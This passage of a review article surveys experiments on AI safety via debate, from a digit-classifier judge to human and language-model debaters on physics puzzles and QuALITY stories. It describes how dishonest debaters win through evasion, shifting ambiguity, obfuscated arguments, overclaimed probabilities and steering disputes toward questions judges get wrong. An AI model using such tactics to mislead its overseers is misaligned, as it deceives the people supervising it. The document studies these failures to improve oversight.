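# Do judges reward truth in AI debate? The experimental evidence

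## What debate asks of its judge and how experiments test it

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose answers people cannot easily check. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who usually knows less than either of them, picks a winner. Developers then train the systems to win. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the idea in *AI safety via debate*, written at OpenAI. It is one of several approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of giving a system accurate feedback when it is better at the task than its overseer. In machine learning, "debate" also refers to methods in which several models discuss a problem and then vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes these methods, which aim to reduce mistakes, from debate before a judge, which is meant for oversight.

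Training rewards whatever wins the judge's verdict, so it pushes systems towards true answers if true arguments win, and towards smooth or confusing arguments if those win instead. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) write in *Confirmation Bias* that truthful arguments should therefore have a systematic advantage in persuading the judge. The honest-judge assumption is slightly stronger. It holds when verdicts favour the true side often enough, and without exceptions that a debater could seek out, for honest argument to be the winning strategy.

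### The protocol and its central claim

In the original protocol, two agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as "reward whoever said the most useful true thing". One agent's win is the other's loss, and each agent tries only to maximise its own chance of winning. After training, developers can stop the procedure once the agents have stated their answers, because the arguing was meant to shape those answers.

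Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The debate follows a single branch of an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, so the judge never surveys all the considerations for and against each place. The hope is that one branch, picked by two strong opponents who are each looking for the other's weakest point, is good evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who watches two professionals play one game of Go can guess fairly well which player is better without being able to evaluate the moves.

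The case for debate depends on a central claim in Irving and colleagues' proposal, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a liar loses to a competent opponent, and at a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone) both agents would tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical one that may hold for some kinds of question and fail for others. It requires the honest debater to find the flaw in a false argument, and the judge to recognise the flaw once someone points it out. Obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments with so many steps that neither the honest debater nor the judge can locate the error, are a problem even for a perfect judge. Most experiments concern the requirement on the judge.

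The 2018 paper also contains a theorem, but it is not evidence about how judges behave. Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Without help, a judge who must finish in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by some fixed power of the question's length, can solve the problems in the class P. With one adviser who supplies answers to check, the judge can settle problems in NP. With two debaters who play perfectly over polynomially many turns, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains both P and NP, and most theorists think it is far larger than either.

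A debate about how many primes lie below some huge number shows how little the judge has to do. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If she is lying about the total, she must also be lying about one of the halves, and Bob says which. They repeat this on the half he picks until they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether that number is prime.

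The judge in the theorem is an algorithm that the theorist may choose to suit the problem. It performs its final check without error and starts with no bias toward any answer. The debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments only analogies. They take from these analogies the idea that, above some threshold of judging ability, the debaters' own capacity becomes the practical limit, and they leave open whether people are above that threshold.

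### A weak classifier as the first judge

In the first experiment, which involved no people or language, Irving and colleagues trained a small neural network on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The network learned to recognise a digit from six non-black pixels picked at random, and was right 59.4% of the time. A version that saw four pixels was right 48.2% of the time. The researchers then stopped training the network and used it as the judge.

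Two debaters saw the full image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and both had to declare their digit at the start. They took turns revealing one pixel each, and the debater whose digit the network scored higher at the end won. The debaters chose their pixels by tree search, trying 10,000 continuations for each move with full access to the judge, so their play was probably close to the best possible. For every image the search tried all nine false digits, and the liar won if any of them succeeded. The honest debater had to beat all nine, so the jump in accuracy does not come simply from cutting ten options to two.

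| Pixels revealed | Judge on random pixels | Debate, liar may change its story | Debate, liar must commit to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate with committed answers raised accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. In announcing the work, OpenAI (2018) suggested that accuracy rose because an image probably has more pixels that convincingly support the true digit than a false one.

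In the games in the middle column, the liar won whenever the network guessed any wrong digit, so the liar could adapt its lie to the pixels already revealed. Much of the gain disappeared. With four pixels and the honest debater moving first, honesty won 51.0% of games, about a coin flip. The same network judged every game, so the rules of a debate can determine whether a judge is good enough or nearly useless.

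Debate also changed the kind of errors the judge made. When the network was given random pixels, its mistakes were scattered over the digits, whereas the successful lies in debate clustered on 8 and 9. A liar could fairly easily pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest debater could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. This small, harmless case of judge hacking, in which a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right, appeared in an experiment where average accuracy rose by almost thirty points.

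None of this transfers easily to people. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not invent any, whereas any sentence in ordinary language can be false. The judge was a classifier, which cannot misread the question, get tired or prefer one conclusion to another, and its designers had trained it with correct labels on the task it was judging. Its only handicap was that it saw only part of the picture. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal concerns debaters who think better than the judge, while their experiment gave the debaters more knowledge instead. Human judges also have problems such as belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. OpenAI conceded in its announcement that humans might be poor judges, either because they cannot judge even the simplest disputed facts or because they believe what they want to believe.

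### The case for testing people

Irving and Askell (2019) turned that concession into a research programme in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Language models at the time could not hold a real argument, but they saw no reason to wait for better ones. If the uncertainty is about the human judge, researchers can have people debate as well as judge, and run a social science experiment without machine learning.

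Irving and Askell considered this urgent because debate might act as an amplifier and make a bad judge worse. Debate would improve the answers of a biased judge who adjusts when someone exposes the bias, but it would push a judge who gladly accepts whatever supports the bias further from the truth, because the debaters would learn to supply it. Debate would then work only for judges above some threshold of ability. Irving and Askell call this threshold an intuition and note that it could be wrong, since the zone between success and failure might be very wide, or the threshold might vary so much from question to question that even strong judges fall short on many of them.

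They wanted experiments to test whether, for a given task and judge, the winning debate strategy is honest. If experimenters recruit debaters at random and the honest ones win, that doesn't settle the question, because the liars may just have been bad at lying. Most people have had little practice at defending a falsehood under cross-examination, and some do it half-heartedly. A trained AI system might not have either limitation, so mistaking the liars' lack of skill for evidence that honesty wins would make debate look safer than it is.

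Irving and Askell encountered two problems when they tried debate with human players. In an informal game, two people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and could reveal a single pixel of it. The honest player usually won. But a judge could spoil the game by asking each player to spend fifteen seconds naming as many details of the picture as possible, which is easy when the picture is real and hard when the player is making it up. An AI system might have no trouble inventing such details. In another trial, experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and a lay judge sided with the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert, who couldn't tell what the judge was thinking, never corrected the misunderstanding. Irving and Askell fixed this in a later debate by letting a judge interject, and everyone who read that transcript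 identified the honest side. They acknowledge that these are anecdotes, but both problems recur in later designs.

Language models have since become fluent enough to argue, so many later experiments use them as debaters, judges or both. The question about the winning strategy applies to those experiments too.

### Three versions of the honest-judge assumption

Reports that "debate works" can mean at least three things.

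1. Judges who read a debate are right more often than under some baseline.
2. The honest side wins more often than the dishonest side when both are equally skilled.
3. The honest side keeps this advantage when the debaters have been through training or selection to win.

It is easy to slide from one to another, partly because the same number often serves for several of them. Take a debate over two answers, one true and one false, between debaters of equal skill, and let *p* be the probability that the honest side wins. Since the judge is right exactly when the honest side wins, *p* is also the judge's accuracy. A debater who draws the true answer wins with probability *p*, and the same debater on the false answer wins with probability 1 − *p*. The difference is the truth advantage:

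*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

The truth advantage is 1 if the honest debater always wins and 0 if the judge picks winners at random. A judge accuracy of 84% gives a truth advantage of 0.68. Below 50% accuracy, the truth advantage is negative, and a debater does better by lying.

A gain over the baseline and a truth advantage can each occur without the other. If judges are right on 90% of a set of questions when they work alone and on 80% after reading debates, the honest side has an advantage of 0.60, but debate has made the judges less accurate. If the questions are deceptive and debate raises judges' accuracy from 40% to 48%, the judges have improved, but the dishonest side still wins more often. Equal skill also matters, because if the better debaters argue the true side more often, a high honest win rate partly measures their skill. Careful experimenters therefore have the same debaters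 argue both sides.

The safety proposal depends on the claim about debaters who train to win, which does not follow from the other two claims. A win rate describes the arguments that a particular set of debaters made, and training changes those arguments. Even when the honest side has a high average win rate, there can be many false arguments that training could find and that would persuade the judge, as some arithmetic shows.

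Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time on three quarters of questions and 35% of the time on the remaining quarter. Average accuracy is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80, and the average truth advantage is 0.60. These averages look good, but on the bad quarter the truth advantage is −0.30. Suppose also that each debater may choose which answer to defend, as in the original protocol, and that two debaters who defend the same answer split the wins evenly. On a question from the bad quarter, a debater facing an honest opponent wins 65% of the time by lying and 50% by being honest. Against a lying opponent, those figures are 50% and 35%. Lying is the better choice whatever the opponent does, so two well-trained debaters would both defend the false answer.

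This depends on the debaters being able to tell the two kinds of question apart. A debater that couldn't would face the judge's average accuracy of 80%, and its best strategy would be to always be honest. Strong debaters with long practice against one judge seem likely to learn the difference, at least roughly. Debaters may also have some control over which disputes reach the judge, because they narrow the debate from a broad question to one specific dispute. If a share *w* of the disputes that reach the judge are the kind it usually gets wrong, its accuracy is 0.95 − 0.60*w*. That is 80% when *w* is a quarter, 65% when *w* is a half, and 50%, the same as chance, when *w* is three quarters.

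*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, lays out the argument that a developer would have to make for the safety of a system trained through debate. This worry is reflected in one of its assumptions, "good human input", which requires human verdicts to reward correct answers reliably enough over the relevant distribution of questions that people actually judge. The institute's post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) formally states a version of this assumption, that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ. The difficulty is choosing μ, which could be the questions people normally meet or the questions that trained debaters bring to them. The post warns that these may be very different. Debaters could concentrate their disputes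 on the small fraction of ordinary questions that people get wrong, in which case a low ε on ordinary questions offers no protection.

One reader of the post asked how anyone could measure ε for questions with no independently known answers. The reply offered only a partial remedy, which was to use larger teams, more expertise and more time to get better answers to some questions. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises the same concern about research by AI agents: optimisation pressure leaves mostly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

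Experiments can test the claim about trained debaters only by training some, or by selecting for persuasiveness in a way that takes less compute. Even then, the result applies only to debaters of the strength tested. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which trains language models with a weaker model as judge, lists among its limitations that the debaters and judge have similar architectures and training data. A person judging a superhuman system might fail in ways that a model judging a similar model would not.

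### The parts of a typical test

Debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows, but experiments need known answers so that researchers can tell whether the judge was right. Irving and Askell's solution was to use questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. The false answer must also be plausible, and the full proof of the true one must be too long for a debater to write out, because otherwise there is nothing to debate. The judge must be able to check something, which rules out questions such as how a coin landed when only the debaters saw it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that tests with known answers simplify "lying" to mean defending the answer that the dataset marks as incorrect, whatever the debater itself would have answered.

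Many experiments take their questions from QuALITY, a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about long English texts, mostly science fiction stories and magazine articles (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). The passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the question writers read them in full. One group of people then answered each question with only 45 seconds of access to the passage, while another group had no time limit. The hard subset, about half of the total, contains the questions that most of the timed readers got wrong but on which the untimed readers agreed. The majority vote of a new group of untimed readers matched the official answer on 93.5% of questions overall and 89.1% of the hard ones. A debate judge who scored in the high eighties on hard questions would therefore be doing about as well as people who had read the passage.

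QuALITY has weaknesses that bear on debate. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for language models that read long texts, reuses some of its questions. It reports correcting or deleting some of them for annotation errors, and finds that extracting paragraphs was enough to solve most questions. A wrong label reverses the roles, so the "honest" debater defends the wrong answer. When one passage settles a question, the honest debater can win by quoting it, so the task is likely to be easier than on the questions that motivate the debate proposal.

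*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with nearly all the usual parts. Two human debaters read a QuALITY story, while the judge saw only the question, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. To reduce the chance that a short quotation would settle the debate, the analysis kept only questions that earlier readers had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context. Each turn allowed 750 characters of argument, of which up to 250 could be quotations that the software certified as genuine. These quotations were the facts the judge could check. The judge saw the speeches only after both debaters had submitted them, because debaters defending the wrong answer tended to take longer and the delay could have given them away. The design is a variant of sandwiching, in which non-experts try to reach answers of expert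 quality and experimenters compare the results with the experts' own answers.

This is a hidden-text setting because the debaters could read something the judge could not. In a visible-information setting, the judge sees everything the debaters see and is weaker only in ability, as when a small language model judges two large ones on a mathematics problem that all three can read. The hidden text, like the hidden image in the digit game, is a stand-in for debaters who think better than the judge, but it may not be a good one. A quotation can show a reader a missing page of the story, but a reader who has the page and cannot follow it needs a different kind of help. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that in earlier work debate helped weaker judges when information was hidden from them but did not consistently beat direct answering when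 it was not, which suggests that the difference matters.

Accuracy after a debate means little without a comparison. The simplest comparison is the unaided baseline, which is the judge's accuracy with no debate and no adviser. In a hidden-text setting, this baseline is close to guessing. The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment began with probabilities between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, and almost any genuine excerpt from the text should improve on that. In a visible-information setting, the judge may already do well alone, so the baseline is much harder to beat, and debate can lower accuracy as well as raise it.

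Michael and colleagues therefore compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge unopposed. The adviser had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer, so a judge who always deferred would be right half the time. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a model to produce outputs people rate highly. If raters cannot tell true from false, that method teaches a model to sound right. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, so debate's gain was 10 points over consultancy, compared with 34 over chance. Other researchers have used open consultancy, where the adviser picks the answer it will argue for. That is usually harder for debate to beat, because a capable adviser mostly picks the right answer and a judge who defers to it is therefore mostly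 right.

Many experiments also record how sure the judge is. A judge is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so that answers given with 90% confidence are correct nine times in ten. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the judge gave a probability for each answer and scored log₂ *q*, where *q* is the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Before any deduction for extra rounds, a judge who gave each answer 50% scored −1, one who put 90% on the correct answer scored −0.15, and one who put 90% on the wrong answer scored −3.32. Under this rule, judges score best on average by reporting what they believe.

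Measuring calibration can reveal differences between protocols that accuracy misses. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with consultancy on factual claims about COVID-19 and measured judges' confidence as well as their accuracy. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, consultancy raised confidence significantly more than debate did. Accuracy doesn't capture this difference, but it matters if a training scheme uses the judge's stated probability as the reward, as Michael and colleagues did when scoring their debaters. The dishonest debater then gets a higher reward when the judge is more confident in the wrong answer.

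## Human debaters before human judges

### OpenAI's physics debates

OpenAI was the first to take up Irving and Askell's proposal. In the second half of 2019, a small team there staged debates with experts arguing and laypeople judging. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain the aim by imagining a physicist whose pay depends on how good the answers look to a layperson. That physicist can be lazy or wrong wherever the layperson won't notice. The team wanted rules that would let the layperson get correct answers from experts anyway, and hoped similar rules would work for training AI systems.

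They first planned a conventional experiment in which debaters would alternate free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, would judge the transcripts. They meant to compare these verdicts with the judges' answers before reading anything and after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer, an early form of consultancy. But they worried that the workers would rush, so they switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

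The team then replaced the statistical comparison with a target. Judges should identify the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate, and everyone involved should feel that the dishonest side was at a fundamental disadvantage. The target was quicker to check than a difference between averages. It was also closer to what the honest-judge assumption requires, because one dishonest strategy that reliably won would count as a failure, however well judges did on average.

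The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful understanding but little mathematics. One is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team had also tried questions about texts that only the debaters could read, but they preferred physics because the concepts themselves confused the judge. Their experiments were therefore close to a visible-information setting.

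Dishonest debaters often won by being evasive. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest side asked what "varying" meant and then added a question of its own, and judges struggled to track which objections still needed an answer. Dishonest debaters also tried to choose the framework for the problem, breaking it down so that individually true claims led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters who spent the debate attacking that framework did worse than those who presented their own case.

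In response, the team gave debates a fixed structure. Both sides simultaneously made a case of two to four claims within 250 characters, then objected to each other's cases. The next round dealt with only one contested objection, and each later round dealt with a smaller point within the previous one. The judge decided the whole debate on the final, narrow claim.

This made evasion harder but ambiguity more useful to a dishonest debater. In the iceberg debates, a dishonest debater argued that when the trapped air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice that remains, its displacement increases, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it includes the air, an increase in displacement would make the water spill, but displacement doesn't increase. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest debater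 could choose the meaning that made that step true. Explaining the trick took more space than the rules allowed and more attention than the judge could give.

The team's remedy was cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent taken at the moment the opponent made a statement, before the copy could know which step would be attacked. If the copy defines "the iceberg" consistently, the honest debater attacks the step that the definition makes false. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Software is easy to copy, but with people the team had to approximate copying, for example by going back and replaying the debate whenever an answer seemed to have shifted. Barnes and colleagues thought that cross-examination helped in practice. In the complexity analogy, it extends what two perfect debaters can prove to the judge from PSPACE to NEXP, a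 class thought to be larger.

*Debate update* describes further tactics and the rules Barnes and Christiano added against them. A dishonest debater could keep the debate going in circles, so they deducted some points from a debater for choosing the topic of the next round. A dishonest debater could also overstate probabilities. If the honest debater gives a claim a 98% chance of being true and the liar gives it 99.99%, the liar looks more accurate 98% of the time, so a rule that only counts wins rewards overclaiming. They replaced it with a scoring rule that penalises confident errors heavily. They found no rule that dealt with obfuscated arguments, which they believed they could construct for every physics question they had studied.

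Barnes and colleagues report no accuracy figures, and at least once the same person argued both sides, so their work can't show how often judges fail. It does show that people who set out to find dishonest tactics found several that worked on capable judges, and that a rule against one tactic could make another possible. The later experiments on reading comprehension measured average accuracy and made no comparable search for dishonest tactics that win.

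### Written arguments about short stories

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used stories and questions from a draft of QuALITY. They hired 14 experienced freelance writers, who read each story in full. For each question, a writer argued for an assigned answer in at most 500 characters and attached one to three excerpts. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was incorrect, because incorrect answers are harder to defend. The final dataset has 2,944 arguments about 112 passages.

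The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a reading test. Three judged each question. They had 90 seconds with the full story, plus 30 seconds to choose an answer. They earned 15 cents per question and another 40 cents for a correct answer, and they saw immediately whether they were right. Workers rotated through three conditions but never judged the same question twice. In the first condition they saw only the story, in the second they also saw both writers' excerpts, and in the third they saw the excerpts and the arguments.

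The wrong answers had to be tempting. Either the hurried readers who tested QuALITY had fallen for them, or readers with unlimited time had rated them the best distractor, or both. Accuracy varied with the source of the wrong answer:

| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Story only | Story and excerpts | Story, excerpts and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups of readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
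| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Unhurried readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

In every row, accuracy rose when judges saw the excerpts, then fell by part of that gain when they also saw the arguments. Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect. Judges who saw both the excerpts and the arguments were still one to five points more accurate than judges who saw only the story. If the excerpts count as part of the debate, as they do in most later hidden-text experiments, this debate helped slightly.

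The judges were somewhat sensitive to features unrelated to truth, such as length. Although correct and incorrect arguments were about equally long, an extra ten words in an argument raised the chance that a judge picked its answer by about 1.2 percentage points. These effects are small, but debaters trained against such judges would probably learn to write more. Of the 91 workers who completed a survey, 21 said they had decided to ignore the arguments, some because they had found too many misleading. This was a reasonable response to unreliable arguments, but it also meant ignoring the honest ones.

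One possible explanation was that the two writers never answered each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* by hiring ten professional writers to rebut the existing arguments. In one story, an alien ship traps a group of humans. One argument was that the ship wanted to deliver them to bounty hunters, and the rebuttal was that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

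The team also chose the judges more carefully, hiring 32 freelancers for a pilot and keeping the 16 who did best. These judges had up to five minutes with the story for each judgment and judged each question twice, after the opening arguments and again after the rebuttals. In the comparison condition, they saw the same excerpts without arguments. They could also abstain, and at first their bonuses made this worthwhile when they were less than 60% sure.

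Without arguments, judges were right 74.8% of the time at both stages, compared with 72.8% after reading the opening arguments and 72.2% after the rebuttals. Wrong answers rose from about 17% to 21%, but the differences were not statistically significant. The team then changed the bonuses so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. With this stronger incentive to be careful, judges gave 4.9 right answers for every wrong one by the second judgment, whether or not they had read the arguments.

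Poor writing doesn't seem to explain the result. Members of the research team rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, and judged that 85% to 90% of the rebuttals clearly responded to the opposing argument. They rated arguments for correct answers slightly higher than those for incorrect ones, but this difference did not make the judges more accurate. They also noticed that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were somewhat debatable even for someone who had read everything.

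### A university debate team

Michael and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier studies, kept the same source of questions but changed almost everything else. Their judges couldn't open the story at all, but they could question the debaters after each round and decide when to stop. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges, and 15 of them had at least a year of competitive debate experience. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team and six were members of the research team. Between February and August 2023, they produced 154 debates and 96 consultancies with human advisers.

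One debate in the paper illustrates how the questioning can help. In the story, a Russian spy called Pashkov sells small arms to Cuban agents, and the question is why. The true answer is that he wants scapegoats, and the false one is that he wants the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that his side welcomes any disturbance close to the United States. The honest debater quoted a report that two arrested Cubans were claiming a Russian had framed them. The judge put 70% on the false answer, partly because the judge mistakenly thought the honest debater hadn't mentioned arms. The honest debater corrected this and later quoted Pashkov planting an invoice he had taken from the Cubans. The judge finished at 99% for the true answer. In a consultancy on the same question, the adviser defended the false answer and the judge didn't reach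 the true one.

The gap between 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04, or 0.0487 after allowing for differences between judges). A rough calculation from the sample sizes gives a 95% range for the gap of about zero to 21 points. The experiment also wasn't perfectly controlled, because the team introduced consultancy only in June, after participants had practised debate for months. Doubtful official answers to a few questions limited how high debate could score. Michael and colleagues estimate a ceiling of about 92.5% from the debaters' own ratings of those answers.

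Almost all of consultancy's disadvantage comes from the dishonest advisers, who fooled the judge 40% of the time. If half the advisers were dishonest, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with honest ones, slightly more often than with debate. At these rates, accuracy with an adviser who tells the truth a share *r* of the time is 0.60 + 0.28*r*, which reaches debate's 84% when *r* is roughly 86%. The real break-even point is probably lower, because judges would trust an adviser more if they knew that adviser was usually honest. These results favour debate over an adviser who lies half the time, but they give little reason to expect the same against open consultancy with a capable and mostly truthful adviser.

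The judges' stated confidence was also more accurate after debates, off by an average of 11 percentage points compared with 17 after consultancies. Their average score was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies. A judge who says 50% at the start and stops scores −1, so judges would have scored better on average by not talking to the consultant at all. They were right in 74% of consultancies, but confident mistakes and extra rounds both lower the score.

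Judges were still too confident at the top of the scale, where overconfidence matters most if their probabilities are to be used as rewards. When they were at least 95% sure after a debate, they were right 88% of the time. Accuracy also varied a lot between judges. The two best made no mistakes in the 36 debates they judged between them, and everyone in the better half was right at least 90% of the time, so some of the others were much less accurate than the 84% average.

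Michael and colleagues went through the wrong verdicts, about two dozen in each protocol, and labelled the causes. A verdict could have several.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side failed to use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument by the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side played on a false intuition of the judge | 29% | 24% |
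| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| Rhetoric or style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser | not applicable | 52% |

Michael and colleagues find this encouraging. More skilled debaters should make fewer of the mistakes in the first row, and a rule could stop judges from deciding too early, whereas stronger advisers should be even better at hiding evidence. But dishonest debaters would improve too. The labels also cover only debates that the honest debater lost, so they don't show how many the honest debater won because the dishonest one argued badly. The researchers admit that this is hard to find out, since someone would have to invent a better lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it.

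They also ran 87 debates and 76 consultancies with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, in place of the human debaters and advisers. Human judges were right in 78% of the debates and 80% of the consultancies, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 used less than half as many new quotations per round as the human participants, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was repetition. It was also bad at defending wrong answers, as judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 adviser defended the wrong answer but only 74% when it defended the right one. Some judges had learned to ask for a summary of the whole story, which could reveal the true answer.

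Michael and colleagues see a trend in these figures. When skilled people replace GPT-4, judges' accuracy rises from 78% to 84% with debate and falls from 80% to 74% with consultancy. If the trend continued, debate would become more valuable as AI systems improved. But the trend rests on two data points for each protocol, and neither GPT-4 result differs significantly from either human result. GPT-4 also differs from the student debaters in more than skill. Its training to be helpful and honest may have made it unusually bad at defending falsehoods, and the team acknowledge that they may not have found the best instructions for it.

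The human debates are stronger evidence, but for a narrower claim. Because debaters were randomly assigned to defend the true or false answer, the 84% is a fair estimate of how often the honest debater wins when both people have similar skill. The debaters had months of practice and a separate leaderboard for defending wrong answers, so they had some incentive to find good lies. Training a model on thousands of debates would create far more pressure to find them, and Michael and colleagues accept that their debaters may have missed a winning dishonest strategy or given up on one too early.

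Michael and colleagues drew their judges from the same group as the debaters, so the judges were as able as the debaters and lacked only the story. The OpenAI judges could see the whole physics problem but didn't understand it, and debate worked much less well there. That difference may explain the results, but too much else differed between the two projects to be sure. Later work with language models as judges, *When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, suggests that ability matters, since debate beat the baselines when the judge was above a capability threshold. Michael and colleagues' group was also small, had long practice and met regularly to review mistakes, so its results are weak evidence of how well ordinary raters would judge. And because the stories were fiction, the judges rarely had an opinion to overcome.

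### Why the results changed between 2022 and 2023

| | One turn (2022) | Two turns (2022) | Open-ended (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 14 freelance writers | 10 more writers, rebutting the 2022 arguments | 19 people, mostly competitive debaters |
| Judges | 194 crowdworkers | 16 freelancers chosen for accuracy | The same 19 people |
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | 5 minutes per judgment | Debaters' quotations only |
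| Judge can ask questions | No | No | Yes |
| Judge's pay | Per question, with a bonus for accuracy | Bonus for accuracy and confidence | Hourly, with a leaderboard |
| Compared with | Excerpts without arguments | Excerpts without arguments | Consultancy |
| Accuracy in the comparison | 72–74% | 74.8% | 74% |
| Accuracy with debate | 68–72% | 72.2% | 84% |

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. The 2022 studies tested whether arguments add anything to excerpts chosen by both sides. The 2023 study compared two opponents with one adviser who lies half the time. Arguments could add nothing to the excerpts while an opponent still helps, because the opponent supplies evidence that a lying adviser leaves out. The size of the gain also depends heavily on the baseline. In another hidden-text experiment, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads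 to More Truthful Answers* reports 88% accuracy for human judges against a naive baseline of 60%. That is a 28-point gain, although the accuracy is only slightly higher than Michael and colleagues' 84%.

The judges' access to the story is probably the other main reason. Michael and colleagues suggest that people who can search the text themselves may pay little attention to what the debaters say about it. This conjecture fits the 2022 finding that judges benefited from excerpts, which showed them where to look, but not from arguments. In a pilot for the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues varied the judges' time with the story between 60 and 120 seconds and found virtually no difference in accuracy, but none of these studies compared judges who could open the story with judges who couldn't in otherwise identical debates.

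Some evidence suggests that adding another round makes little difference. Rebuttals did not help in 2022, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which used language models as debaters, found judges equally accurate after one turn and two. Michael and colleagues argue that the important feature is having no fixed end, because a debater who may always face another reply has more reason not to lie. They also credit the judge's questions. Their pilot debates without questions were more confusing, but they never measured the effect of either feature separately. OpenAI's judges could also ask questions, but the physics debates were still unreliable.

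The debaters in 2023 were probably more skilled, but the only evidence on skill is the comparison with GPT-4, which has the problems described above. The number of quotations can't explain debate's advantage over consultancy, because human consultants quoted more per round than debaters and revealed more of the story (5.8% against 3.5%). Getting quotations from both sides may matter a great deal, but the 2023 experiment did not separate that from the effect of the arguments.

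Studies have only partly tested the effects of practice and payment. The crowdworkers in the first 2022 study improved by about four points as they gained experience, but by a similar amount in every condition, so practice did not make the arguments more useful to them. Choosing the best judges for the second study didn't help either. Both groups had far less experience than the 2023 participants, who had months of judging, debating and feedback, and no one has tested the effect of that difference. In the two-turn study, bonuses for caution changed how often judges abstained but did not make the arguments more helpful. No one compared hourly pay with pay per answer.

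A fairly cheap experiment could settle part of this. Researchers could take the debate data that Michael and colleagues released, remove the speeches, and show only both sides' quotations to new judges who haven't read the stories. If those judges were right about 84% of the time, the benefit of debate would come from having two opponents choose the evidence, and the arguments would have contributed little, as in 2022.

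## Language-model debaters selected for persuasiveness

Researchers can't easily make a human debater more or less persuasive, so Michael and colleagues had to infer their trend from groups that differed in several ways at once. With a language model, researchers can vary how extensively the same model searches for a convincing argument. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues did this with both people and models as judges, and found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Supporters of debate would hope for this result, since training also makes debaters more persuasive, but how far it carries over to training depends on why accuracy rose.

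### Hidden stories and verified quotations

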